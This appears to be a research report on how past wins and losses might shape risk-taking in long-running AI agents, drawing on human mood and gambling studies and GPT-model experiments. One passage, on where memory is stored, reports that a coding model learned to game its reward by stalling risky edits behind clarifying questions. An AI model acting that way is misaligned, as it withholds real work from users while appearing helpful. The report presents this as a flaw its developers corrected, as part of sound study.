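# How Past Wins and Losses Affect Risk-Taking in Long-Running AI Agents

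## What an outcome-history state is and where an AI agent could keep one

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a description of a situation, picks an action, reads the result and goes on to the next decision. Some agents keep a record of their past in a growing conversation or in notes that they save. People also retain the effects of past outcomes, partly as mood. Mood rises after runs of better-than-expected results and falls after runs of disappointments, and it affects how people value the next outcome and which risks they take. Researchers can ask whether AI agents have anything that works this way without first settling whether the agents feel anything.

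Suppose two copies of the same agent each buy stock for a small shop. Every morning, each copy can buy one of two crates. The plain crate always brings a profit of $30. The sealed crate has an equal chance of bringing a $160 profit or a $100 loss, odds that are well established from thousands of past sales. Last week both copies bought the sealed crate five days in a row. One made a profit four times and the other only once. On Friday the owner reset both cash balances to the same amount, so on Monday the copies have the same money and face the same crates and odds. The lucky copy now buys the sealed crate, and the unlucky copy buys the plain one. One such pair proves little, since a language model's output is partly random. But if the difference persists over hundreds of pairs, last week's results are affecting this week's purchases.

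The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For the sealed crate, that is half of $160 minus half of $100, or $30, the same as for the plain crate. A *reward prediction error* is the outcome received minus the outcome expected. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* gives this definition for both animal learning theory and machine learning. A win on the sealed crate is an error of +$130, and a loss is an error of −$130. The plain crate always pays the expected $30, so its error is always zero. Over the week, the lucky copy's errors add up to +$390 and the unlucky copy's to −$390. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) treats *mood* as a running average of recent reward prediction errors, in which older errors count for less. A *decay factor*, γ, between 0 and 1,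 sets how fast their weight shrinks.

In this literature, risk means the spread of possible outcomes. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, notes that it is often measured by variance or standard deviation, and that the word covers the chance of winning as well as the chance of losing. The plain crate has a standard deviation of zero and the sealed crate one of $130. *Risk-taking* is a preference for the option with more widely spread outcomes, or a larger stake, at the same expected value. The expected value has to be the same because otherwise turning down the riskier option need not show caution. If the sealed crate could lose $200 instead of $100, its expected value would be −$20, and an agent could turn it down for that reason alone.

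An *outcome-history state* is anything an agent carries forward that summarises its past outcomes and can affect its later choices. Examples include a tally of wins or a line in a notes file recording that sealed crates keep going wrong. The term doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. The two crate buyers show *path dependence* because they have the same evidence about the present but choose differently as a result of their different pasts. To test for it, a researcher needs *matched histories*, which are pasts built to carry the same evidence about the present decision while differing in luck or order.

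Language models show path dependence even where luck plays no part. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) tested models with an ambiguous request and its clarification, in both orders. The information was equivalent by the end, yet both models in the comparison succeeded less often when the ambiguous version came first. The paper treats this as only an early sign, because a model that simply gives more weight to recent text could produce a similar pattern. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that in bandit tasks, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, small accidental asymmetries became stable preferences that new evidence did little to shift. This looks more like sticking with an early choice than like a mood, so even a solid gap between a lucky and an unlucky copy of an agent could come from such a choice.

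### Where the state can sit

Surveys of AI memory, such as *AI Meets Brain* (2025), usually list three places to store information: the model's weights, the text in its context, and external storage. For an agent that runs a business, the lasting results of its earlier actions can also serve as a fourth record of its past.

The *weights* are the numbers in the model's network that training adjusts. In most working agents, training is over and the weights stay fixed, so a run of good results does not change them. The software company Cursor, however, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to its work and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward scheme did not penalize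 it for code it had not written. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply if the team had not noticed and changed the reward.

Here, past outcomes changed an agent's willingness to take risks by changing its weights. But this is a poor model of the two crate buyers, because the cause was a flaw in the reward rather than luck, and every copy of the new version inherited the result. Each training cycle also pools billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from user interactions, so one copy's bad week would most likely have little effect on the average.

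The *context* is the text a model is given when it produces its next words: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual page for developers building on its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with every request. A test feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. Developers may also write the model's side of the earlier conversation themselves, so an experimenter can show a model a record of losses that never happened.

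When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, Anthropic's servers can replace it with a summary, which Anthropic's *Memory tool* calls compaction. The summary could easily keep the judgment that the week was poor but leave out the count of one win in five.

*Persistent memory* is text or records that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session with a fresh context. By default, though, it also writes notes for itself and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of each later session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. When developers build their own agents with the memory tool, Anthropic automatically instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. An opinion that an agent formed in a session that went badly can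 therefore be among the first things it reads in a later session.

External facts about the agent's situation can also record past outcomes. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had language models run a simulated football club for twenty years, over roughly 340 to 400 decision points. Each decision opens as a fresh conversation, and the agent's plans and reasons carry over only through a notebook it writes. The simulator separately supplies the club's cash, its league position and the board's confidence in the manager, so a bad year would still show in the cash and league position if the notebook were lost. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for a vending business that an agent runs for a simulated year. Each request contains a fixed instruction, the current state of the business and up to eight short summaries of recent steps.

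Unlike notes, external facts often change the decision itself. In the vending simulation, a run ends in bankruptcy at a net profit of −$500. An agent at −$450 is right to refuse a crate with a possible loss of $100, whatever the expected value, because the loss would bankrupt it. At +$450, the same agent wouldn't have this reason to refuse. The shop owner had to reset the balances on Friday because otherwise the two copies would have faced different decisions, which would have been enough to explain a difference in their choices.

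These four places do not include a mood that lingers inside the model between requests. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that compute their internal state (their *activations*) from the text they read, using a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words as they process each new one. The software usually caches intermediate results to avoid computing them twice. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes activations and caches as session-level memory that need not persist across independent interactions, whereas changes to the weights can. An ordinary cache holds only what the same weights would compute again from the same text, so deleting it only slows the model down.

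*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) measured emotion-related activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no evidence that the model holds an emotional state in persistent neural activity, though it can track one by attending to earlier parts of its context.

So a lasting mood in such an agent has to be stored in text, in records or in changed weights. This lets researchers run an experiment that they can't run on a person. If they give a fresh copy the unlucky copy's conversation, notes and balance, it is equivalent to the unlucky copy for the purpose of the next decision. Removing that material also removes the effect of the unlucky week.

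### When a change in behaviour is learning

An agent should change its behavior in response to outcomes. If it kept calling a tool that no longer works for a month, it would be broken. *Justified learning* is a change in choice that the evidence in past outcomes supports. *History-driven bias* is a change in choice that past outcomes cause beyond what their evidence supports. The rest of this report depends on distinguishing the two, which in simple cases can be done by hand calculation.

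Suppose an agent has a tool that succeeded in 170 of its last 200 runs, and a rival tool that succeeded in 120 of 200. A simple Bayesian estimate treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start and then updates on the record. The result is the same as adding one success and one failure to the counts:

(170 + 1) / (200 + 2) = 171/202 ≈ 0.847

Now the tool fails once more:

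171/203 ≈ 0.842

The estimate has moved by less than half a percentage point. The rival tool's estimate is 121/202, or about 0.599. If the better tool's reliability is stable and each failure is independent of the last, it would have to fail 84 times in a row before its estimate fell below the rival's. An agent that switches after one failure has overreacted, even though the failure really happened.

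Of course, nobody should still believe in independent failures after the eighty-fourth. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% suspicion that the tool has gone down and will fail every time until someone repairs it. A working tool fails 15% of the time and a dead one always does. After one failure, the probability that the tool is dead is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15) ≈ 0.063

and the chance that the next run succeeds is about 0.937 × 0.85, or 0.80, still far ahead of the rival. After a second failure in a row the probability of a dead tool jumps to about 0.31. The chance of success drops to about 0.59, which is just below the rival's. So an agent that switches after two failures has learned something if outages last, and has fallen for chance if failures are independent. Its behaviour is the same in both cases. To say which it is, one has to know what the agent had reason to believe about the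 tool.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports an experiment based on this kind of arithmetic, with 256 invented tasks that each include a log of two tools' past runs. In every task, the better tool's success rate would still be at least ten percentage points higher if it failed once more and the worse tool succeeded once more. Half of the logs include a statement that failures are independent one-off events, and in those tasks Nakayashiki counts a switch to the worse tool as an error. The other half omit this statement, so a new failure might signal a current fault, and a switch counts only as a choice against the tool with the better record.

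Human mood can also either help or mislead. Eldar and colleagues argue that it is useful where rewards are related. If rain has made fruit plentiful on every tree, a pleasant surprise at one tree is evidence about the next, and an animal whose mood is rising will raise its expectations faster than one that learns about each tree separately. Where rewards have no such connection or momentum, as with the sealed crates, the same mechanism can produce excessive optimism or pessimism.

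### Three links

A mood-like effect in an agent needs all of the following:

1. Past outcomes change some state that the agent carries forward.
2. That state changes what the agent chooses.
3. The change goes beyond what the evidence in those outcomes supports.

In people, mood also feeds back on itself. A low mood makes the next outcome seem worse than it was, which adds another disappointment to the average. An agent could satisfy all three links without this feedback. For example, a single pessimistic note could bias its choices for months without becoming more pessimistic.

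Each case that follows must be checked against these three links. A model that reports less happiness after losing has shown at most the first, since a report is not a choice. A model that bets less after losing may have shown the first two, but the third is missing if its balance had shrunk until ruin was close, or if the losses taught it something true about the odds. The crate buyers would show all three links, because the odds were settled, the balances were equal and neither copy had anything to learn from last week.

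## Gambling tasks with happiness ratings, in people and in GPT models

Psychologists have often given people a choice very similar to the one the fictional crate buyers face. In their version, a person repeatedly chooses between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and rates their happiness every few choices. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, used these ratings to work out how past outcomes combine to affect mood. Another group has since given a text version of the task to four of OpenAI's GPT models.

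### The task and the equation

In the first experiment, 26 people each made 150 choices while lying in a brain scanner. Every gamble had two equally likely outcomes. In some trials, people chose between a sure gain and a gamble between nothing and a larger gain. In others, they chose between a sure loss and a gamble between nothing and a larger loss. In the rest, they could take nothing or accept a gamble that might win or lose. When they gambled, they waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three choices, they answered the question "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a cursor along a line from very unhappy to very happy. Each person gave 63 ratings, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

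They then fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Here t is the current trial, and each sum runs over every trial j from the first to the current one.

- w₀ is the baseline, the rating that the person drifts back to when nothing is pushing it up or down.
- CRⱼ is the certain reward, meaning the sure amount if the person took it on trial j. It is zero if the person gambled.
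- EVⱼ is the expected value of the gamble, if the person took it. Otherwise it is zero.
- RPEⱼ is the gamble's reward prediction error. It is also zero if the person took the sure amount.
- γ is the decay factor, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly each kind of event moves the rating.

For the shop, buying the plain crate would enter the equation as a certain reward of $30. A sealed crate that made a profit would enter as an expected value of $30 and a prediction error of +$130. The equation covers more than mood as the previous section defined it, because happiness ratings depend on certain rewards and expected values as well as prediction errors.

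All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on expected value was smaller than the weight on prediction error. A higher expected value makes people happier when they choose a gamble, but it also makes any given result more disappointing, and the second effect is larger. Suppose a gamble pays £0. If the other possible outcome was £2, the expected value was £1 and the prediction error was −£1, so the net effect on happiness is w₂ − w₃, which is negative. If the other possible outcome was a £2 loss, both signs flip and the £0 makes the person happier.

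On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's happiness ratings (r² = 0.47, standard deviation 0.21 across people). That's a good fit for such an imprecise measure, though it was much better for some people than for others.

### Why total earnings don't explain the ratings

Participants did not become happier on average as their winnings grew. The average balance rose from £20 to £28.51 during the experiment, while average happiness went from 60 to 54, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

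Unlike the happiness equation, a running total leaves out what the person expected and counts old winnings as much as recent ones. If someone takes a sure £1 on every trial, their earnings grow by £1 each time without limit. Their happiness rises at first, but each pound counts for less as more trials pass. At γ = 0.61, the average in this experiment, the combined effect levels off at 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6 times the effect of a single pound.

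Rutledge and colleagues checked this by fitting the equation to the first 140 trials and then predicting each person's final happiness rating from the last ten trials alone. The prediction errors had almost no correlation with total earnings (r² = 0.003). If total earnings mattered in their own right, participants who earned more should have ended up happier than predicted.

People may have lost track of their money. In a second experiment, 22 people could see their total at all times, including while they rated their happiness. Earnings were now modestly related to the change in happiness (r² = 0.19). In the ten-trial check, the remaining relationship was not significant (r² = 0.094), but with only 22 people, a real correlation of about 0.3 could easily fail to reach significance. So the evidence that earnings don't affect happiness is weaker when the total is visible.

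In a third experiment, 21 people saw the results of only about half of their gambles, which let the researchers separate the effects of payoffs and expectations. Happiness rose with the payoff and fell with the expected value, as expected if people react to the difference between the two. The researchers then collected ratings from 18,420 unpaid players of a smartphone version and split the players into 92 groups. All three weights were positive in every group.

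### How long an outcome lasts

A person can compute the sums in the equation without remembering every trial, by keeping track of only the current distance from the baseline. Each new trial multiplies this distance by γ and adds the effect of the newest outcome. The distance is an outcome-history state in the sense used here, and γ determines how long an outcome continues to affect it.

An outcome from ten trials ago has a weight of γ¹⁰, which is about 0.03 at γ = 0.7 and 0.35 at γ = 0.9. If a sealed crate brought a loss with a prediction error of −$130, then ten purchases later that error would have the same effect as a new one of about −$4 at γ = 0.7 or −$45 at γ = 0.9. In a long run of trials, γ¹⁰ is also the share of the total weight that falls on outcomes ten or more trials back. After an unlucky fortnight and another ten purchases, an agent at 0.7 would therefore keep almost none of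 the fortnight's effect, while an agent at 0.9 would keep about a third.

The average γ of 0.61 in the scanner experiment implies a short memory. An outcome from five trials ago has about 8% of the effect of a new one, and one from ten trials ago has less than 1%. γ varied a lot between people, though. At γ = 0.8, an outcome from five trials ago still has 33% of the effect of a new one, and at γ = 0.4 it has only 1%.

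### A replication and two complications

In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) registered their criteria for success, then repeated the experiment with 50 people. The equation fitted about as well as before (R² = 0.54), all three weights were positive, and prediction errors again had a larger weight than expected values. With the average weights, winning a gamble between nothing and €0.40 raises happiness by about 4 points out of 100, and losing it lowers happiness by about 2. A sure €0.15 adds about 2 points.

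The decay factor did not match. It averaged 0.81, which leaves about 12% of an outcome's weight after ten trials. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues suspect the difference arose because their participants could see their running total except while rating. If they're right, how long a mood lasts depends partly on what the person can look back at, and a language model usually has the whole record in its context.

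A comparison of nine candidate equations also failed to confirm that this one is the best. It came first for only 26% of people, and an equation with payoffs but no prediction errors came first for 20%. The equation summarizes how ratings move in this task reasonably well, but it shouldn't be treated as a law of mood.

People knew the odds in both experiments, so they had nothing to learn. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) gave 75 people a task that required them to learn the odds. On each trial, the person bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed each car's prize, which varied at random, but people had to estimate each car's chance of winning from past races. This separates two kinds of surprise. If someone thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning and it wins, the *probability prediction error* is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, regardless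 of the prize. The reward prediction error also depends on the size of the prize.

Happiness ratings tracked probability errors more closely than reward errors. In the stable version of the task, where one car was always the better bet, probability errors explained 50% of the variation in ratings and reward errors explained 38%. In the volatile version, where the better car changed every 20 trials, they explained 44% and 39%. A plain count of recent wins and losses explained ratings in the volatile version about as well as the best equation did, so that version gives weaker evidence that people were comparing results with a precise expectation.

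Two other results bear on AI agents. People considered prize size when they chose a car, even though it barely affected their happiness, so choices and ratings can respond to different things. People also learned about three times as fast in the volatile version, as they should when old evidence soon becomes outdated. But the decay factor of their happiness, which reflects how long past outcomes affect mood, barely changed (0.59 and 0.63).

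*The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Rutledge, challenges the assumption that recent events matter most. It keeps the decay factor but redefines the expectation, which in the original equation is the average of the two payoffs on offer, as the average of every outcome the person has received so far. The first outcome is then the whole of the expectation on trial two, half of it on trial three and a third of it on trial four, while the tenth outcome never makes up more than a tenth of any expectation. Because mood depends on the sum of these expectations over time, early outcomes get more weight through them than late ones do.

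This version predicted people's next ratings better in every sample. In a random task like the original, with 60 people, the median squared error fell by about 4%. In a task that adjusted itself to push mood up, then down, then up again, it fell by about 14%, and by about 40% among adolescents diagnosed with depression. Keren and colleagues caution that recent outcomes still count in their equation through the prediction errors, so they can't simply conclude that early events matter more overall.

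Some of the early weighting can also reasonably be explained as justified learning. Participants weren't told the odds of winning, and the odds changed in the tasks with good and bad stretches, so they used the evidence available, past results, to form expectations. The disagreement over whether early or recent outcomes weigh more still matters for an agent that runs for months. The effect of a bad first week fades if recent outcomes dominate, but could influence the agent's reports long after its luck improves if early outcomes do.

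### The same task for GPT models

In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the task into text and gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model completed 30 separate sessions of 90 trials, starting each session with 500 points and instructions to earn as many as possible. In each trial, the model chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, then saw the result. Every two or three trials, it rated its happiness from 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers used data from 747 people with an average age of about 21.

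GPT-3.5 dates from March 2023 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced them with far more capable systems. The results are useful as a demonstration of the method but a poor guide to what a current agent would do. Wang and colleagues warn that the trends they found might not hold after a large change in how developers build or train models.

GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not differ significantly. Only GPT-4.1 matched the human rate. The higher rates may reflect better choices rather than a greater appetite for risk. An agent that simply maximised expected value would gamble on 55% of the trials, and GPT-4.1 came very close to that. Only nine of the 90 trials isolated risk-taking, as defined here, by offering a gamble and a sure amount with the same expected value. On the other 81, a model could gamble more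 often just by recognising when the gamble was the better bet.

The researchers also estimated *loss aversion*, the weight a loss gets relative to a gain of the same size, where 1 means equal weight. It fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1, with people close to GPT-4 and GPT-4o in between. Suppose an agent can take an even chance of winning 40 points or losing 20, or a sure zero. The gamble is worth 10 points on average, but at 2.72 the possible loss counts as 54 points, so the agent turns it down (leaving aside the model's other parameters). At 0.57 the agent would accept an even chance of winning 40 or losing 54, which loses 7 points on average.

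I would not lean on the exact figure of 0.57, though.

 The fitting procedure did not allow values below 0.5, so an average of 0.57 means that most sessions ended up close to the floor.

Models and people both gave higher happiness ratings after gains than after losses, and the happiness equation fitted well (average pseudo-R² of 0.65). None of the models differed significantly from people in how strongly prediction errors affected the ratings. Every model had a higher baseline than people, and the baseline did not change significantly from version to version.

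The decay factor did rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and again to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which did not differ significantly from each other. It was comparable to people's in the two older models and higher than people's in the two newer ones. The paper confusingly calls this factor "affective decay", although a higher value means that the effect of an outcome fades more slowly. Because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 react similarly to people to each surprise but the effect fades more slowly, a run of luck would shift their ratings more, and for longer, than it would shift people's.

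Wang and colleagues connect the rise to newer models' better handling of long contexts. But the one-number version of the equation shows that γ is also high when each rating starts from the last one and moves a little. A model with its earlier ratings in the conversation could do this just to stay consistent, without going back over the outcomes. The researchers also compared only two equations, both with the same kind of decay, so they did not check for the early weighting that Keren and colleagues found in people. For GPT-4o, an equation with payoffs but no prediction errors fitted marginally better than the standard one, so it isn't clear that this model's ratings depended on expectations.

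### Does the rating predict the next gamble?

Wang and colleagues did not test whether the last result or happiness rating affects the next choice. They fitted one model to the choices and another to the happiness ratings. In the choice model, the probability of gambling depends only on the amounts on offer in the current trial and a few fixed traits, such as loss aversion. The model could therefore produce the same estimates for a session in which GPT-4.1 gambled more after every win and one in which wins had no effect on its gambling.

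So the study supports only the first of the three links, that past outcomes change something the agent carries forward. Even that support is tentative, because the ratings may just be a plausible continuation of the text. Language models learn from much human writing in which people are pleased to win and sorry to lose.

The missing test would not be hard to run on the 2,700 choices each model made. A researcher could check whether a gamble was more likely right after a higher rating, holding constant the amounts on offer and the points total. The odds are always 50:50, so a past win carries no information about the next gamble. If GPT-4.1 gambled more after a lucky run, learning about the odds could not explain it. To separate the effect of the rating from that of the luck itself, the researcher would also need sessions with the same outcomes and no happiness questions.

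Reported feelings may not explain choices. In the car-racing task, prize size affected people's choices but had little effect on their happiness. Marks and Vollberg (2026) found in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that newer models' ratings of how gains and losses would feel did not reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did. However, experiments that manipulated people's mood, instead of only asking about it, give direct evidence that mood changes how people learn from the next outcome.

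## How mood changes learning and risk-taking in people

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, placed a wheel of fortune between slot-machine games to test whether winning or losing on the wheel would change how much people valued later rewards. A wheel of fortune is a convenient way to change people's mood because its result is unrelated to what they do next.

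### A wheel of fortune between slot machines

Participants played three games of 42 trials each. Every game had three new machines, which paid 25 cents with a probability of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and participants had to learn by trial and error which were better. Between the first and second games, they watched the wheel turn for 42 seconds. The researchers had rigged it so that half the participants won $7 and half lost $7, in real money. Finally, everyone played a test game with all nine machines. A win now earned 50 cents, but the screen no longer showed the results, so participants had to rely on what they had already learned.

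In the test, people chose between equally good machines from different games. An unbiased person should like a 0.6 machine from before the wheel about as much as one from after it. If a good mood makes a 25-cent win seem larger, people who won on the wheel should prefer the later machine, and those who lost should prefer the earlier one.

The researchers excluded eight people whose test choices were no better than chance, leaving 56 participants, 26 of whom had played in a brain scanner. Winning on the wheel raised mood by 0.38 on a scale from −5 to 5, and losing lowered it by 0.97, but the difference between winners and losers was no longer significant by the third game. Only people who scored high on the Hypomanic Personality Scale, a questionnaire about unstable mood, showed the predicted bias in their choices.

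The evidence for this is decent but limited. The difference between high and low scorers was borderline significant (P = 0.05) both in the group tested in the scanner and in the group tested outside it. Getting the same result twice is reassuring, but each person made only six test choices between a machine from the first game and an equally good one from the second.

For the high scorers, this is a bias rather than learning, because the wheel carried no information about the machines. Getting richer can't explain it either, because a person who has just won $7 should, if anything, care less about another quarter. The wheel also had no detectable effect on people's stated estimates of how often each machine paid (P = 0.88). They seem to have learned the odds correctly and still preferred the machines they had encountered in a better mood. Asking an AI agent only for its estimate of the odds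 could therefore miss a similar bias.

The brain scans showed a similar pattern. In people with higher questionnaire scores, the striatum, a region whose activity follows reward prediction errors, responded more strongly to slot-machine wins after a lucky spin and more weakly after an unlucky one.

### The loop, step by step

Eldar and Niv turned the idea into a learning model. A machine pays a reward r, the player expects v, and on every trial the model goes through four steps:

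1. Mood scales the reward: perceived reward = r · f^m
2. The prediction error uses the perceived reward: δ = r · f^m − v
3. The expectation moves towards the perceived reward: v ← v + αδ
4. The running average of errors moves towards the latest error: h ← h + η(δ − h), and m = tanh(h)

Here α and η are learning rates between 0 and 1, and h is mood as used so far, with a decay factor γ of 1 − η. The tanh function maps h to a value between −1 and 1, which limits how much one very large surprise can distort the next reward.

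The number f sets the strength of the bias. At f = 1, mood has no effect on perceived rewards. At f = 1.3, a reward of 10 seems like 13 in the best possible mood and like 7.7 in the worst. In the scanner group, a quarter of participants had an estimated f above 1.3. Across all 56 people, f rose with the questionnaire score, but the correlation was 0.30, so the score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in f.

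In a small example of the loop, two players use a machine that always pays 10 points, and both have learned to expect 10. A wheel then gives one player a surprise of +7 points and the other −7. With both learning rates at 0.1, h becomes 0.7 for the lucky player and −0.7 for the unlucky one. If f is 1.2, m on the lucky player's first trial is tanh(0.7), or about 0.604, so the 10 points seem like 10 × 1.2^0.604, or about 11.16.

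| Trial | Lucky: h before | Perceived reward | Error | New expectation | Unlucky: h before | Perceived reward | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 11.16 | +1.16 | 10.12 | −0.70 | 8.96 | −1.04 | 9.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 11.22 | +1.11 | 10.23 | −0.73 | 8.92 | −0.97 | 9.80 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 11.27 | +1.04 | 10.33 | −0.76 | 8.90 | −0.90 | 9.71 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 11.30 | +0.97 | 10.43 | −0.77 | 8.89 | −0.82 | 9.63 |
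| 5 | 0.82 | 11.31 | +0.89 | 10.52 | −0.78 | 8.88 | −0.75 | 9.55 |

After five identical payments, the lucky player expects 10.52 points and the unlucky player 9.55. The lucky player's mood has also risen, from 0.70 to 0.83, although nothing good has happened since the wheel spin. With f = 1, both players would still expect 10, and the lucky player's mood would have faded to 0.41.

### When the loop becomes unstable

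The lucky player's errors are already shrinking because the expectation is catching up with the inflated reward. Once it does, the good surprises stop and mood starts to fall. The same 10 points then seem smaller than the player has learned to expect, and this disappointment lowers mood further. Eventually the expectation drops below 10 and the cycle reverses. Depending on the numbers, these swings either die out or go on indefinitely.

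The following derivation of the boundary, for a model that updates trial by trial, is this report's own. Let x = v − r be the gap between the expectation and the true reward. When x and h are both small, tanh(h) is close to h and f^h is close to 1 + h ln f. Writing k for r ln f, the prediction error is roughly kh − x, and one trial changes the two quantities to:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αkh

h′ = −ηx + (1 − η + ηk)h

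The determinant of this pair of equations, 1 − α − η + αη + ηk, is the factor by which a small patch of possible (x, h) values grows or shrinks in area on each trial. The swings die out if it is below 1. (A system with two variables must meet two other conditions as well, but this one always does when f is at least 1 and both rates lie between 0 and 1.) Rearranging gives:

r ln f < 1 + α/η − α

For r = 10 and both rates at 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.9, so f must stay below about 1.21 for the loop to be stable. Eldar and Niv's condition treats change as continuous and lacks the final −α, so its limit is about 1.22. They report persistent oscillations in a simulation at f = 1.2, just inside both limits. This close to the limit, the linear equations imply that a small swing takes about 180 trials to halve, so a stable loop can look unstable for a long time.

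Fast learning makes the loop safer. If α rises to 0.3 while η stays at 0.1, f can safely go as high as 1.45, because expectations catch up before mood builds. The risk is greatest when learning is slow and mood reacts quickly.

The limit on f also depends on the units of reward. If a researcher scores the same payment as 1 instead of 10, the limit rises from 1.21 to 6.7, because h is an average of errors in those units and tanh does not rescale them. Anyone who fits this model to an AI agent therefore can't compare the agent's f with a person's, or call that value dangerous, without checking how each task scores rewards.

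Nobody in the experiment went through such a cycle. The experiment contained one large surprise, and Eldar and Niv say that testing the instability would take a series of them. They propose the model as a possible explanation for conditions such as bipolar disorder, in which moods usually cycle over months.

### Later tests of the effect on learning

Other experiments have found weaker or more conditional effects. In the two studies of *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, a wheel of fortune again changed people's mood but had no significant effect on how often they chose the better shape in a learning task. This conflicts less with the earlier findings than it seems to, because if mood inflates every reward in a game by the same factor, the best option in that game stays the best, and the bias appears only when people compare options from different games.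 The studies did find differences in preference 24 and 48 hours later.

*A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* used a wheel with stakes of £7 to £9, and each participant won once and lost once. It reports that an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, caused good mood to affect learning. The strength of the loop may therefore depend on a person's brain chemistry as well as temperament.

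Results are also mixed when mood isn't induced with a wheel. In *What is in the feedback?*, sad participants learned no worse than happy or neutral ones. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found that happier people reacted less to negative feedback in one task, but found no relationship between mood and learning in another.

Measuring the strength of the loop in one person is harder still. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) simulated 75 trials of mood ratings for each of a set of artificial people with known settings, then tried to recover the settings from the ratings. They recovered the weight of feedback well, but for the effect of mood on perceived feedback, the correlation between true and recovered values was below 0.40 with a realistic amount of noise. The result doesn't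 carry over exactly to Eldar and Niv's work, because Carrillo and colleagues used an additive version of the loop and fitted it to ratings, whereas Eldar and Niv fitted theirs to choices. It is still a good reason to distrust an estimate of an individual's f from a short experiment.

Carrillo and colleagues also point out that this kind of loop turns small differences in early events into large differences in later mood. Two people with the same temperament could look different just because one had a better first ten trials.

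### Why such a bias could be useful

Eldar and colleagues extend their fruit-tree argument to changes over time. If fruit becomes more plentiful in early spring, it will probably keep increasing, so a learner who only averages past harvests will keep underestimating the next one.

Their version of the model adds mood to the reward instead of multiplying: v ← v + α(r + fm − v), where m is now the plain running average of r − v. Suppose the reward goes up by one unit on every trial and α is 0.1. Without mood, the expectation eventually lags the reward by 10 units, because a tenth of that error matches the one-unit rise per trial. With f = 1, mood settles at the size of the lag and doubles the correction, so the lag is only 5 units. This is what Eldar and colleagues mean by mood as *momentum*. A good mood represents recent improvement and speeds up learning accordingly.

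If the reward then stops rising, the learner's mood is still at 5 and keeps inflating rewards. With η also at 0.1, the expectation overshoots the true reward by about 1.2 units before falling back. Eldar and colleagues argue that mood is most useful if it lasts only until expectations have caught up, and that a mood that is too strong or lasts too long is harmful.

In *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage* (2022), Bennett, Davidson and Niv tie mood to a person's own actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, the *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value the agent can expect in that situation. A shop that earns $60 where it usually earns $50 has an advantage of $10, and so does a shop that earns $20 where it usually earns $10. In this theory, mood is a running sum of these advantages, in which older ones count for less.

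This sum could help people choose actions as well as predict rewards. Programmers who train neural networks often add part of the previous adjustments to each new one, so that the network keeps moving in a direction that has been working instead of reversing at every noisy result. Bennett and colleagues suggest that mood affects behaviour in a similar way, so that a person on a good run would push on with whatever they have been doing.

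Both theories assume that recent success is evidence about what comes next. That is true while fruit is ripening or a person's skill is growing, and the resulting optimism is a crude but justified form of learning. But a person whose mood responds automatically can't switch off the response when the assumption is wrong, as it is with a wheel of fortune.

### Mood and risk

The slot-machine experiment concerns how people value rewards after receiving them. Mood can also change how they weigh a risk before taking it, with no learning in between. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues tested this in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making* (2018) by alternating a general-knowledge quiz with an unrelated physical challenge. They created good and bad runs by making some stretches of the quiz easier than others and telling people that some of their wrong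 answers were right.

After each quiz question, people could accept or decline a challenge to squeeze a handgrip with just the right force. They saw how much they could win or lose and how precise they had to be. The researchers told them that the quiz didn't affect the challenge. They never revealed whether a squeeze had succeeded, so people couldn't learn from the results.

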